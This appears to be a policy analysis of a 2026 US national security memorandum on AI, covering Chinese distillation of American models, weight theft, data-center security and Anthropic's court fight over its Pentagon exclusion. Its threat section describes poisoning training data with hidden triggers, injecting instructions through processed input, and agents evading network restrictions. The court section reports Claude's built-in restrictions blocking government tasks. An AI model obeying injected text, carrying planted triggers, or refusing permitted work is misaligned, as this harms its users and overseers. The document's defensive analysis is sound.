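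Sharing data between vendors helps because copiers spread their requests over several vendors and switch automatically when one blocks them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission approve narrow exchanges of security data, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. However, sharing also spreads mistakes. If one vendor wrongly flags a small company as a copier, the company could lose access to every leading model in the same week.

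Vendors can also hide a model's reasoning, showing users only a summary or nothing. Many models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and this text is especially valuable for training because it contains the method as well as the result. However, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training text without access to the original reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for honest users to find out where an answer went wrong.

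The agencies' most troubling recommendation is that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying, to make the answers less useful as training data. This could work well against a lab that collects millions of answers and can't check each one. But an honest user whom the vendor suspects by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The advice also conflicts with the vendor clause, since deliberately worsening a model's answers degrades the model. A military unit testing a translation tool on the vendor's own service might send 50,000 similar messages in a day, which the vendor's software could flag as a distillation campaign. Agencies that use hosted models should therefore make sure their contracts exempt their accounts from this defense.

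### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, but public evidence does not support a claim that strong. Even a Just Security article that favors sanctions on the labs concedes that the record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

The volumes suggest that copying has limits. DeepSeek, the best known of the accused, made less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, though it may have copied OpenAI's models more heavily. Even at 5,000 tokens each, the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total about 144 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. A copier therefore still has to build a capable model of its own first. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter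 a great deal late in training, when a model learns to write software or use tools, and most of the campaigns targeted these skills.

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models also fit poorly with the strongest claim. SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate figures, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 26 points in September 2023 and by only 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the lead had grown to 9 points, although several of the accused companies were copying during that year, according to the agencies. The lead might have grown further without the copying. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

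Copied models may also score better on benchmarks than their abilities warrant. The April White House memo conceded that they do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Kratsios worried they could seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If so, some Chinese progress is less useful than it looks.

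Distillation probably saves Chinese labs considerable time and money in giving their models particular skills, especially programming, but they could not use it without their own engineers and a large supply of chips.

### Partnerships, chips and delays by December 2026

It is unconfirmed whether the four officials formed any partnerships by the 3 October deadline. The September advisory is the clearest public sign of the cooperation that Trump ordered, but any company can read it, and Kratsios had already promised such information in April, before the memorandum. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a bill that month to identify foreign copiers publicly and authorize sanctions against them.

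The Commerce Department instead restricted access to chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses when overseas data centers provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Chinese labs had used such centers to run Nvidia processors without importing them. The rule does not mention NSPM-11's partnerships or prohibit copying, but it makes copied answers harder to use, because a lab needs chips to train a model on those answers. Anthropic had made this argument for export controls in February.

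A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported the first clear signs of an effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next main model, partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, according to one unnamed person. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

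The delay at Z.AI is better evidence that copying mattered than any count of exchanges, because the lab fell behind schedule when answers from American models became harder to get. But the account of the delay comes from one anonymous source, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets the model match others about three times its size. The safeguards that slowed Z.AI came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and no public evidence shows that the NSA helped with them.

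## Measures to secure AI models and data centers

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 covers both distillation, which produces an imperfect copy of a model, and theft of the weights, which gives the thief the model itself. Other orders extend to the data, software, chips and buildings a model depends on. The White House text defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "from design through deployment". Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read a system's weights or its users' data, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system, and availability means that it works when people need it.

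### Threats from training to use

An attacker could target the intelligence unit's radio translator at any stage, from its training to its daily use.

| Threat | One way it could happen | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Hackers trick an engineer into giving up a password, then copy the file | Few people with access, physical login keys, encryption, limits on outgoing data |
| Poisoned training data | A hostile state posts web pages that pair a rare phrase with a wrong translation, and the company trains on them | Records of where data came from, filtering, tests for hidden triggers |
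| Tampered software or chips | Somebody hides code in a free software library the company uses, or alters a server during shipping | Digital signatures, inspection on delivery, trusted suppliers |
| Insiders | An employee in debt sells the weights | Vetting, a second person's approval for sensitive actions, access logs |
| Attacks on data centers | Saboteurs cut the power or the cooling | Guards, backup power, a second site |
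| Manipulation in use | An enemy radio operator reads out an instruction to ignore the rest of the message, and the model obeys | Narrow permissions, human checks, tests with hostile inputs |

The size of the weights file makes it easier to protect. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills a terabyte. If its servers can send out only one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs about six weeks to copy it over the network, which gives the company time to notice. Users would not notice the limit, because an hour of translated text takes up far less than a gigabyte. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

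Poisoned data is harder to detect because an attacker needs so little of it. In 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The attack took no more documents on the largest model they tested, which had 13 billion weights, than on the smallest. Subtler effects, such as a plausible mistranslation, may be harder to produce, but a company cannot assume that a huge training set will make a few poisoned documents harmless.

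Attackers can manipulate a language model in use because it receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. No complete defense is known, so the practical approach is to limit the damage. If a translation model can send email as well as return text, for example, manipulation might cause it to leak the whole archive rather than just skip a warning. In the spring of 2026 the NSA issued guidance on AI agents, jointly with Australian and other agencies, and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

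Some protections conflict. The vendor clause encourages agencies to hold the model's weights themselves or to leave a spare copy with a third party. That makes agencies less likely to lose access to the model, but every extra copy is another target for thieves. A classified network is probably safer than most companies' servers, but the third party's servers may not be.

### Help for companies through the AI Security Center

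Trump listed six kinds of help that the section 4(c) partnerships "may include", but required none of them. One is threat intelligence, such as an NSA warning to a company that foreign hackers are planning a break-in, with a description of the servers they use. Another is joint red-team exercises, in which government and company staff attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. A third is help with vetting employees, for which agencies can use records that a private employer can't see. The other three are joint security research, better physical and cyber protection for data centers, and technical support like that for defense contractors.

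The NSA's AI Security Center runs these partnerships. The NSA says the center's goal is to defend "the Nation's AI" by using intelligence and working with industry, universities and other agencies. The center is part of a larger NSA unit that already helps defense contractors protect their networks, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The center also advises a joint NSA and Cyber Command project on how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. By October 2026, the NSA had renamed the center the Super Intelligence Security Center, following the administration's new term for AI.

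Section 4(c) gives no named role to the Homeland Security Department or CISA, though CISA coordinates security advice for the country's critical infrastructure. Data centers depend on power lines and water supplies, which the NSA knows less about. CISA might not be able to do much more at present, because it lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. It was also missing from the White House's new AI task force in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

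### The NSA director's authority over government systems

The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, can only offer companies help with their own systems, but he has authority over the government's. As National Manager under NSPM-12, he can direct an agency head in an emergency to take "any lawful action" with a national security system, including one that another organization operates for the agency. He could therefore have an agency disconnect the translator even if a vendor hosts it. The vendor clause would not prevent this, since it restrains only companies and adversaries.

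The White House text allows an emergency directive on either of two grounds. The first, which SecurityWeek's account stressed, is intelligence that an adversary can attack these systems and intends to. The second is a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk serious enough to be a "substantial threat". A flaw discovered by an academic could therefore qualify, even without evidence that anyone plans an attack.

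A company's own training computers are not a national security system unless the company operates them for an agency as part of one. Rudd therefore has no power under NSPM-12 to order better physical security at the building where a company trains its next model, which is where the newest weights are. He needs the company's consent or a contract to do that.

### The risk strategy and what a baseline might contain

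In section 5(e), Trump ordered the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance that sets baseline security practices. The strategy is meant to protect "America's most critical AI systems", many of which belong to companies. But the baseline applies to the national security enterprise, so companies would have to follow it only if agencies put it into contracts.

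Section 6 also defines "AI incident response", but none of the orders in the public text use the term. It may appear in the classified annex, or the drafters may have cut a passage that used it and forgotten to remove the definition.

A baseline would probably start with ordinary computer security. The NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (September 2026) tells the Pentagon, its contractors and operators of national security systems to start by listing everything on their networks, requiring more than a password to log in, and installing patches. They should then divide their networks into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others, and monitor the networks continuously. The NSA tested these measures against AI-generated attack plans.

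The second part would cover AI itself. For the translator, the baseline might require encrypted weights, a record of where the training data came from, signed software, a limit on outgoing data and a second person's approval before anyone copies the model. It might also cover accidents. In October, the NSA (2026) and others, including CISA and the civilian standards agency, recommended ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its user's intent during training or testing, for example by getting around network restrictions.

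How strict these rules should be depends on the attacker. The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a think tank. It has five levels, and each describes the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by leading state hacking units
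- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states

The NSA's first steps on cyber hygiene correspond roughly to level 2. A model that China's intelligence services badly want needs level 5, which RAND thought no company could reach in 2024 without the government's help. The need for that help is the best argument for section 4(c). But the higher levels are expensive and slow down research, since engineers can't easily experiment on isolated machines that need two people to unlock them. The memorandum doesn't set a level, so the strategy would have to specify which models justify the expense and the slower research.

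### Standard test methods and the test range

Section 5(f) calls for standard methods of "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". In engineering, these words have separate meanings. To test a translation model, for example, engineers run it on sample messages, and to evaluate it, they judge the results. To verify it, they check it against its written requirements, such as translating 95% of the samples correctly. To validate it, they check whether analysts can do their work with it. A model can pass verification but fail validation if the samples were clean studio recordings and the real messages are full of static.

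The methods must also cover "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems". Trump did not define either term. Conformity verification probably means confirming that the system in use is the one that testers approved. A computer can do this by calculating a short digital fingerprint from the model's weights file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. This check would reveal that a vendor had swapped models after testing, but not that it had hidden unwanted behavior in the model beforehand. Sustainment presumably means keeping the system secure and retesting it while it is in use.

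The most realistic trials would take place on an AI test range, an isolated network with copies of real systems and classified data. As on a missile range, failures there would hurt nobody. Testers could run an agent in a replica of a base's logistics network and see what it broke. In section 4(b), Trump asked only that the plan for more computing capacity include a range, if Congress provides the money. In his part of Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and the talent and computing power it needs.

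### What companies and the government get from each other

The government can help an AI company by intercepting a foreign agency's communications or searching classified records for a job applicant's name, which the company cannot do itself. In return, the government gets a closer look at how the company works. Officials who test its defenses learn where the weights are, who can reach them and perhaps what the next model can do. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not specify what kind of access. It could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside the government, or testing the security of classified networks with a model.

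The government's encryption warning in December 2026 is an example of this exchange. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three did. The exchange gave the government early notice of a danger and the companies a public warning that carried more authority than their own would have.

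The NSA also has interests that can conflict with a company's. It has been studying how well Anthropic's Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to a New York Times report that Defense One relayed. If the agency found a flaw in a model that foreign officials also used, it might prefer exploiting the flaw to reporting it. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, but NSPM-11 does not extend that procedure to AI models. A partnership agreement could require the NSA to report any flaw it finds in a partner's systems.

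### Participation, vetting and test results

Because participation is voluntary, a careless company can decline, and if its model is stolen, people who never chose the risk could be harmed. Defenders can reply that companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, but a lab may lose much less from a theft than the public would. Purchasing contracts can impose baseline security requirements on companies that sell to agencies, but they wouldn't cover a developer with no government customers.

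Others worry that participation is not really voluntary. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He names no sources for this, though the government has shown with its June 2026 export controls that it will intervene. If he is right, a company that wants its next release to go smoothly has a reason to accept the NSA's security help too. VandeHei himself considers the arrangement smart and proactive.

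Staff vetting affects individuals more directly. Many AI researchers were born abroad, and background checks usually treat foreign relatives and contacts as possible risks. The memorandum does not specify who should be checked, what would disqualify them or how they could respond. A government contractor's employee can normally appeal the loss of a security clearance, but a researcher whom a private company quietly drops after an official warning might never learn why. Vetting can also be slow. Anthropic's facility clearance, for example, took 18 months. Companies can reduce these problems by checking only the few people who can access the model weights, and by relying more on controls that work against anyone, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights.

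NSPM-11 also has no rule on whether a vendor may see how its model performed in the agencies' tests. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA tells developers its assessments of their models' hacking abilities only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, objected that companies cannot see or contest the classified benchmark, Breaking Defense reported. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the testing, according to Horizon. But a June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that someone had told the Commerce Department's civilian testing center to stop publishing its findings.

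Even if secrecy toward the public is justified, withholding from a company the exact message that makes its translator skip a warning is hard to defend, because the company cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. Agencies could give developers the full results in private and publish a summary of what they tested and how many models passed. Without such evidence, outsiders have to trust the NSA, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

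### Published and unpublished work by December 2026

The NSA published the cyber hygiene guide in September and the incident guidance in October, but did not present either as a product of NSPM-11. Both are advice, and neither is the joint strategy that Trump ordered. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also planned to reorganize into five mission centers, including one for AI, starting in October.

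It is unconfirmed whether officials sent the strategy or the test methods to the White House by 3 October, or whether the computing plan provides for a test range. The strategy should eventually appear in some form, because section 5(e) refers to review "prior to publication". For the test methods, section 5(f) adds "where appropriate", so they could be in use without being published.

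## March to December 2026: the court cases over Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic filed two court cases on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had excluded the company under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under them to go to different courts. Anthropic won one case in August and lost the other in September, so the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its systems.

### Two laws and two courts

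Congress passed the first law, section 3252 of title 10, when it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. A company challenges its exclusion under this law in a federal trial court, which in Anthropic's case was the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a company challenges its exclusion directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. It has 60 days from the notice of its exclusion to file a petition there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that Hegseth had made a separate designation under each law. Overturning one therefore leaves the other in force.

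| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Systems affected | National security systems | The Pentagon's information systems in general, including contractors' work on them |
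| Where a company can sue | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost, 25 September |

The early rulings were in line with the final ones. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

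On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of Anthropic, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Their decision, as published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also called a refusal by Anthropic the "impetus" for the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges suggested at the 19 May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough for the exclusion.

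### The California ruling of 27 August

Lin held that all three of the measures she had blocked in March were unlawful retaliation for speech.

To win on that ground, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

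Government lawyers argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had spoken publicly about how the government should use AI, a subject well beyond one contract. The government did not dispute that its response would deter others. Lin relied mainly on officials' words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the designation, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's hostility in the press.

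The government then had to prove that it would have acted over the contract alone. Lin thought it had failed, partly because the Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions applied. She also thought the government's new argument weakened its case. Its lawyers now said the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. If so, she reasoned, signing the contract would not have spared Anthropic.

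This last inference is weaker than the evidence from officials' statements. The Pentagon could reply that a company willing to sign would have seemed less likely to tamper with a model, and Hegseth had said in February that agreement would prevent the designation. But a dispute over military uses of Claude does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using it, or why Hegseth issued his order to contractors. The government conceded that the order had no basis in law, but he never withdrew it.

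Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The Pentagon had misunderstood how much access Anthropic had to Claude, and the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

She concluded that Congress had aimed section 3252 itself at "covert acts or hacks", and that openly insisting on a contract term is neither. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires. He had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he sent six committees identical letters with no such explanation. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

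Anthropic lost on a few points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

Lin decided to set aside the designation and the order to contractors, and to permanently forbid the agencies from carrying out the measures. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense customers. Lin did not require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies could still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

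*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another vendor, which Lin allowed, but a poor one for banning Claude at civilian agencies. Joel Thayer had also filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, where fifteen supported Anthropic.

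### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in Anthropic, No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court considered only the exclusion under the 2018 Act, not Trump's ban or Hegseth's order to contractors.

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. It saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reading, if Anthropic makes Claude refuse a task the Pentagon wants done, it has manipulated Claude so as to deny its use.

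Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so the right to decline an update gave it little protection.

This is a better argument than Michael's original claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but it applies to every company that trains models. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests of each version were inadequate. Katsas gave more weight to what might happen if a test missed something. Defense News reported that he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

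The majority also cited past incidents. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this incident was a misunderstanding. None of the incidents involved a secret change to a model.

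The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Hegseth's February ultimatum supports this view, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's view. Both motives were probably present, so the First Amendment question depends on whether the Pentagon would have acted on the contract dispute alone. It probably would have excluded Claude from its own systems, but the dispute alone seems much less likely to have led to the wider measures, which only Lin reviewed.

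The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. Hegseth had claimed urgency, which Anthropic argued was unjustified. The judges thought any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its reasons on 19 March, received Anthropic's reply and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. They also did not require milder measures, because Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

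### Judge Henderson's dissent

Because "manipulate" appears in the same list as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

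In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The law's wording partly supports both sides. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests that it no longer required the supplier to be an enemy. But a company can act deceptively without being an enemy, so the change does not settle what "manipulate" means. The majority's reading covers almost every software company, because nearly all build limits into their products. Henderson's reading is more convincing for that reason, though it would leave the Pentagon with only ordinary purchasing powers against a vendor that openly restricts its product.

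### How both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different decisions under differently worded laws. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that those conclusions do not control the 2018 Act. A supplier whose openness about its restrictions keeps it from counting as a saboteur under section 3252 can therefore still count as a manipulator under the 2018 Act.

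The constitutional holdings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered Michael's memo, and they disagreed about retaliation and about whether the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic later. Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, and only the Supreme Court can resolve a conflict between the Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit.

In practice, the Pentagon can bar a contractor from building Claude into a system it supplies to the military, but Hegseth cannot stop the same contractor from using Claude in its payroll office. The State Department is free to buy Claude.

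### New versions and the vendor clause

Officials could apply the D.C. Circuit's reasoning to NSPM-11's vendor clause, although the court did not interpret the memorandum. If training the next version of a deployed system counts as controlling that system, then every vendor that supplies new versions has the "capability" the clause forbids.

The clause, however, allows material changes that the government knows about and approves. If officials test a new version of the intelligence unit's radio translator and accept it, they have approved the change, but they may not know everything that changed, since tests can miss a rare refusal.

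A vendor could reduce this problem by listing every important change in the training data, as well as disclosing deliberate refusals. It could keep the old version running until the new one had worked alongside it for some months. It could also hand over the weights from before the last stage of training, with the tools to complete the training, so that the agency or an independent contractor decides which requests the translator refuses. This last option gives the agency the most control, but it requires skilled staff, and a badly trained model may be less reliable than the one the vendor would have delivered.

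None of these steps removes the vendor's influence over the earlier training. To avoid that influence, an agency would have to train its own model from the beginning, and it would probably end up with a much weaker translator.

The majority found a risk even though Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov after delivery. OpenAI kept more control over its models, yet the Pentagon signed a contract with it. The safest way for a vendor to comply may therefore be to accept the Pentagon's terms, even though this does not reduce the vendor's technical control.

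### Canceling contracts again under the memorandum

In June, Shanahan thought that if the administration lost in court, it could use NSPM-11 as a new basis for canceling Anthropic's contracts. Tillipman doubted this would work. The Pentagon has had less need to try since September, because its exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 Act still stands. The idea would matter more if Anthropic won on appeal, or if an agency outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, wanted to drop the company.

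The memorandum gives agencies no new power to end contracts, but it does give them a reason that never mentions Anthropic, which could help them in court. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim against an executive order despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points, because the order itself had no retaliatory language and rested on legitimate security concerns. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put the insults in their orders. NSPM-11 is much more like the order in the Ninth Circuit case than like Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

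Tillipman's doubts are still well founded. Section 3(b) requires a repeated "pattern of conduct", and Lin has already held that most of Anthropic's publicly known conduct is no basis for punishment. A judge would ask what had changed since February. An agency would have a stronger case if it could cite something new, such as a refusal to accept the vendor clause in a 2027 contract. Ending a contract for convenience and buying a better or cheaper model from someone else would be safer still.

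It is unclear how many of Anthropic's federal contracts are left to cancel. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but government lawyers later argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin said that was because of her March injunction.

The 2018 Act is now a stronger tool than section 3(b) for an agency that wants to exclude a vendor. The Act does not require repeated conduct or, on the majority's reading, a bad motive, and heads of other agencies can also use it.

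### What a terminated company could argue

A company that loses a contract under section 3(b) cannot sue for breach of NSPM-11, so it would have to challenge the termination itself. The usual claim is breach of contract, brought before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The company may recover money this way but will rarely get the contract back.

It could also claim retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from termination for their speech. But the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the agency's interests. Lin thought this more lenient test did not fit Anthropic's case, because the government had done far more than end a contract. She found that Anthropic would also win under that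 test, which would apply to an ordinary termination under section 3(b).

Suppose two companies refuse to sign the vendor clause. The first says nothing publicly, and the agency records only the refusal. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, that company has almost no retaliation claim. The second company's chief executive also criticizes the agency in a newspaper, and an official files the article as evidence of a "pattern of conduct". The second company then has the kind of evidence that persuaded Lin. Careful officials will keep such articles out of the file, which will make real retaliation harder to prove.

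To support a claim of unfair procedure under the test Lin applied, a company must show that the government damaged its reputation and also took away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. Losing one contract is not enough. A public finding under section 3(b), followed by cancellations at several agencies, might meet that test, especially since the order also covers subcontracts. Agencies would be wise to hear the company's side first, though the memorandum does not require it.

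Finally, the company could argue that the agency's stated reason was false. Lin found several signs of this in Anthropic's case. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the government later changed its account of the danger. But a court may treat a dispute over a single canceled contract as a claim for money and send it to the Court of Federal Claims.

### Rehearing and other steps since September

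On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, wrongly excused him from giving the notice Congress required, denied it due process, and overlooked his words about the company's "ideology". The Pentagon declined to comment.

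The due process argument may be the easiest for the full court to accept, because it relies on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. On 18 August, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the court held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, so Anthropic could also win on due process and remain excluded. To end the exclusion, Anthropic probably needs the judges to adopt Henderson's reading of "manipulate" or Lin's view of retaliation.

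Later in October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The judges had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that they would probably take it. Morse's evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. That is a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most such requests.

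Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude unless the judges suspend the designation, which the panel refused to do in April. If the court declines, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court for review.

In the California case, the government would normally have had 60 days to appeal Lin's final judgment, until around the end of October. There is no confirmation that it appealed, or that the two sides have since settled or signed a new contract.

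## June to December 2026: how Congress responded

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to NSPM-11. It responded most fully in the still unfinished defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, the annual act that sets Pentagon policy. Much of that bill predates the memorandum. House committee leaders published drafts on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and their committee approved the bill 44 to 12 on 4 June, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11 (MeriTalk). The Senate committee finished six days later. Liang attributes the senators' interest to growing unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, including Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use".

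### First reactions

The most prominent demand for hearings concerned measures other than NSPM-11. Within days of the signing, Senator Warren asked Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. She objected to the voluntary review of new models under Executive Order 14409, which she called a "free pass" for AI companies, The Next Web reported. She also blamed the Commerce Department for loopholes that may have let advanced chips reach companies tied to China's military. It is unclear whether Scott held the hearings. Warren's July letter to Hegseth about vendors' contracts and Senator Gallego's June letter about autonomous weapons were closer to the memorandum's subject.

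Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the memorandum as "an important step". Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* reports that he praised its attention to technical staff, secure computing, testing and autonomous weapons. The group's statement does not mention the vendor clause or the end of Biden's safeguards. In it, the group urges Congress to strengthen the AI provisions in the defense bill. Carson's approval is therefore consistent with much of what the critics wanted.

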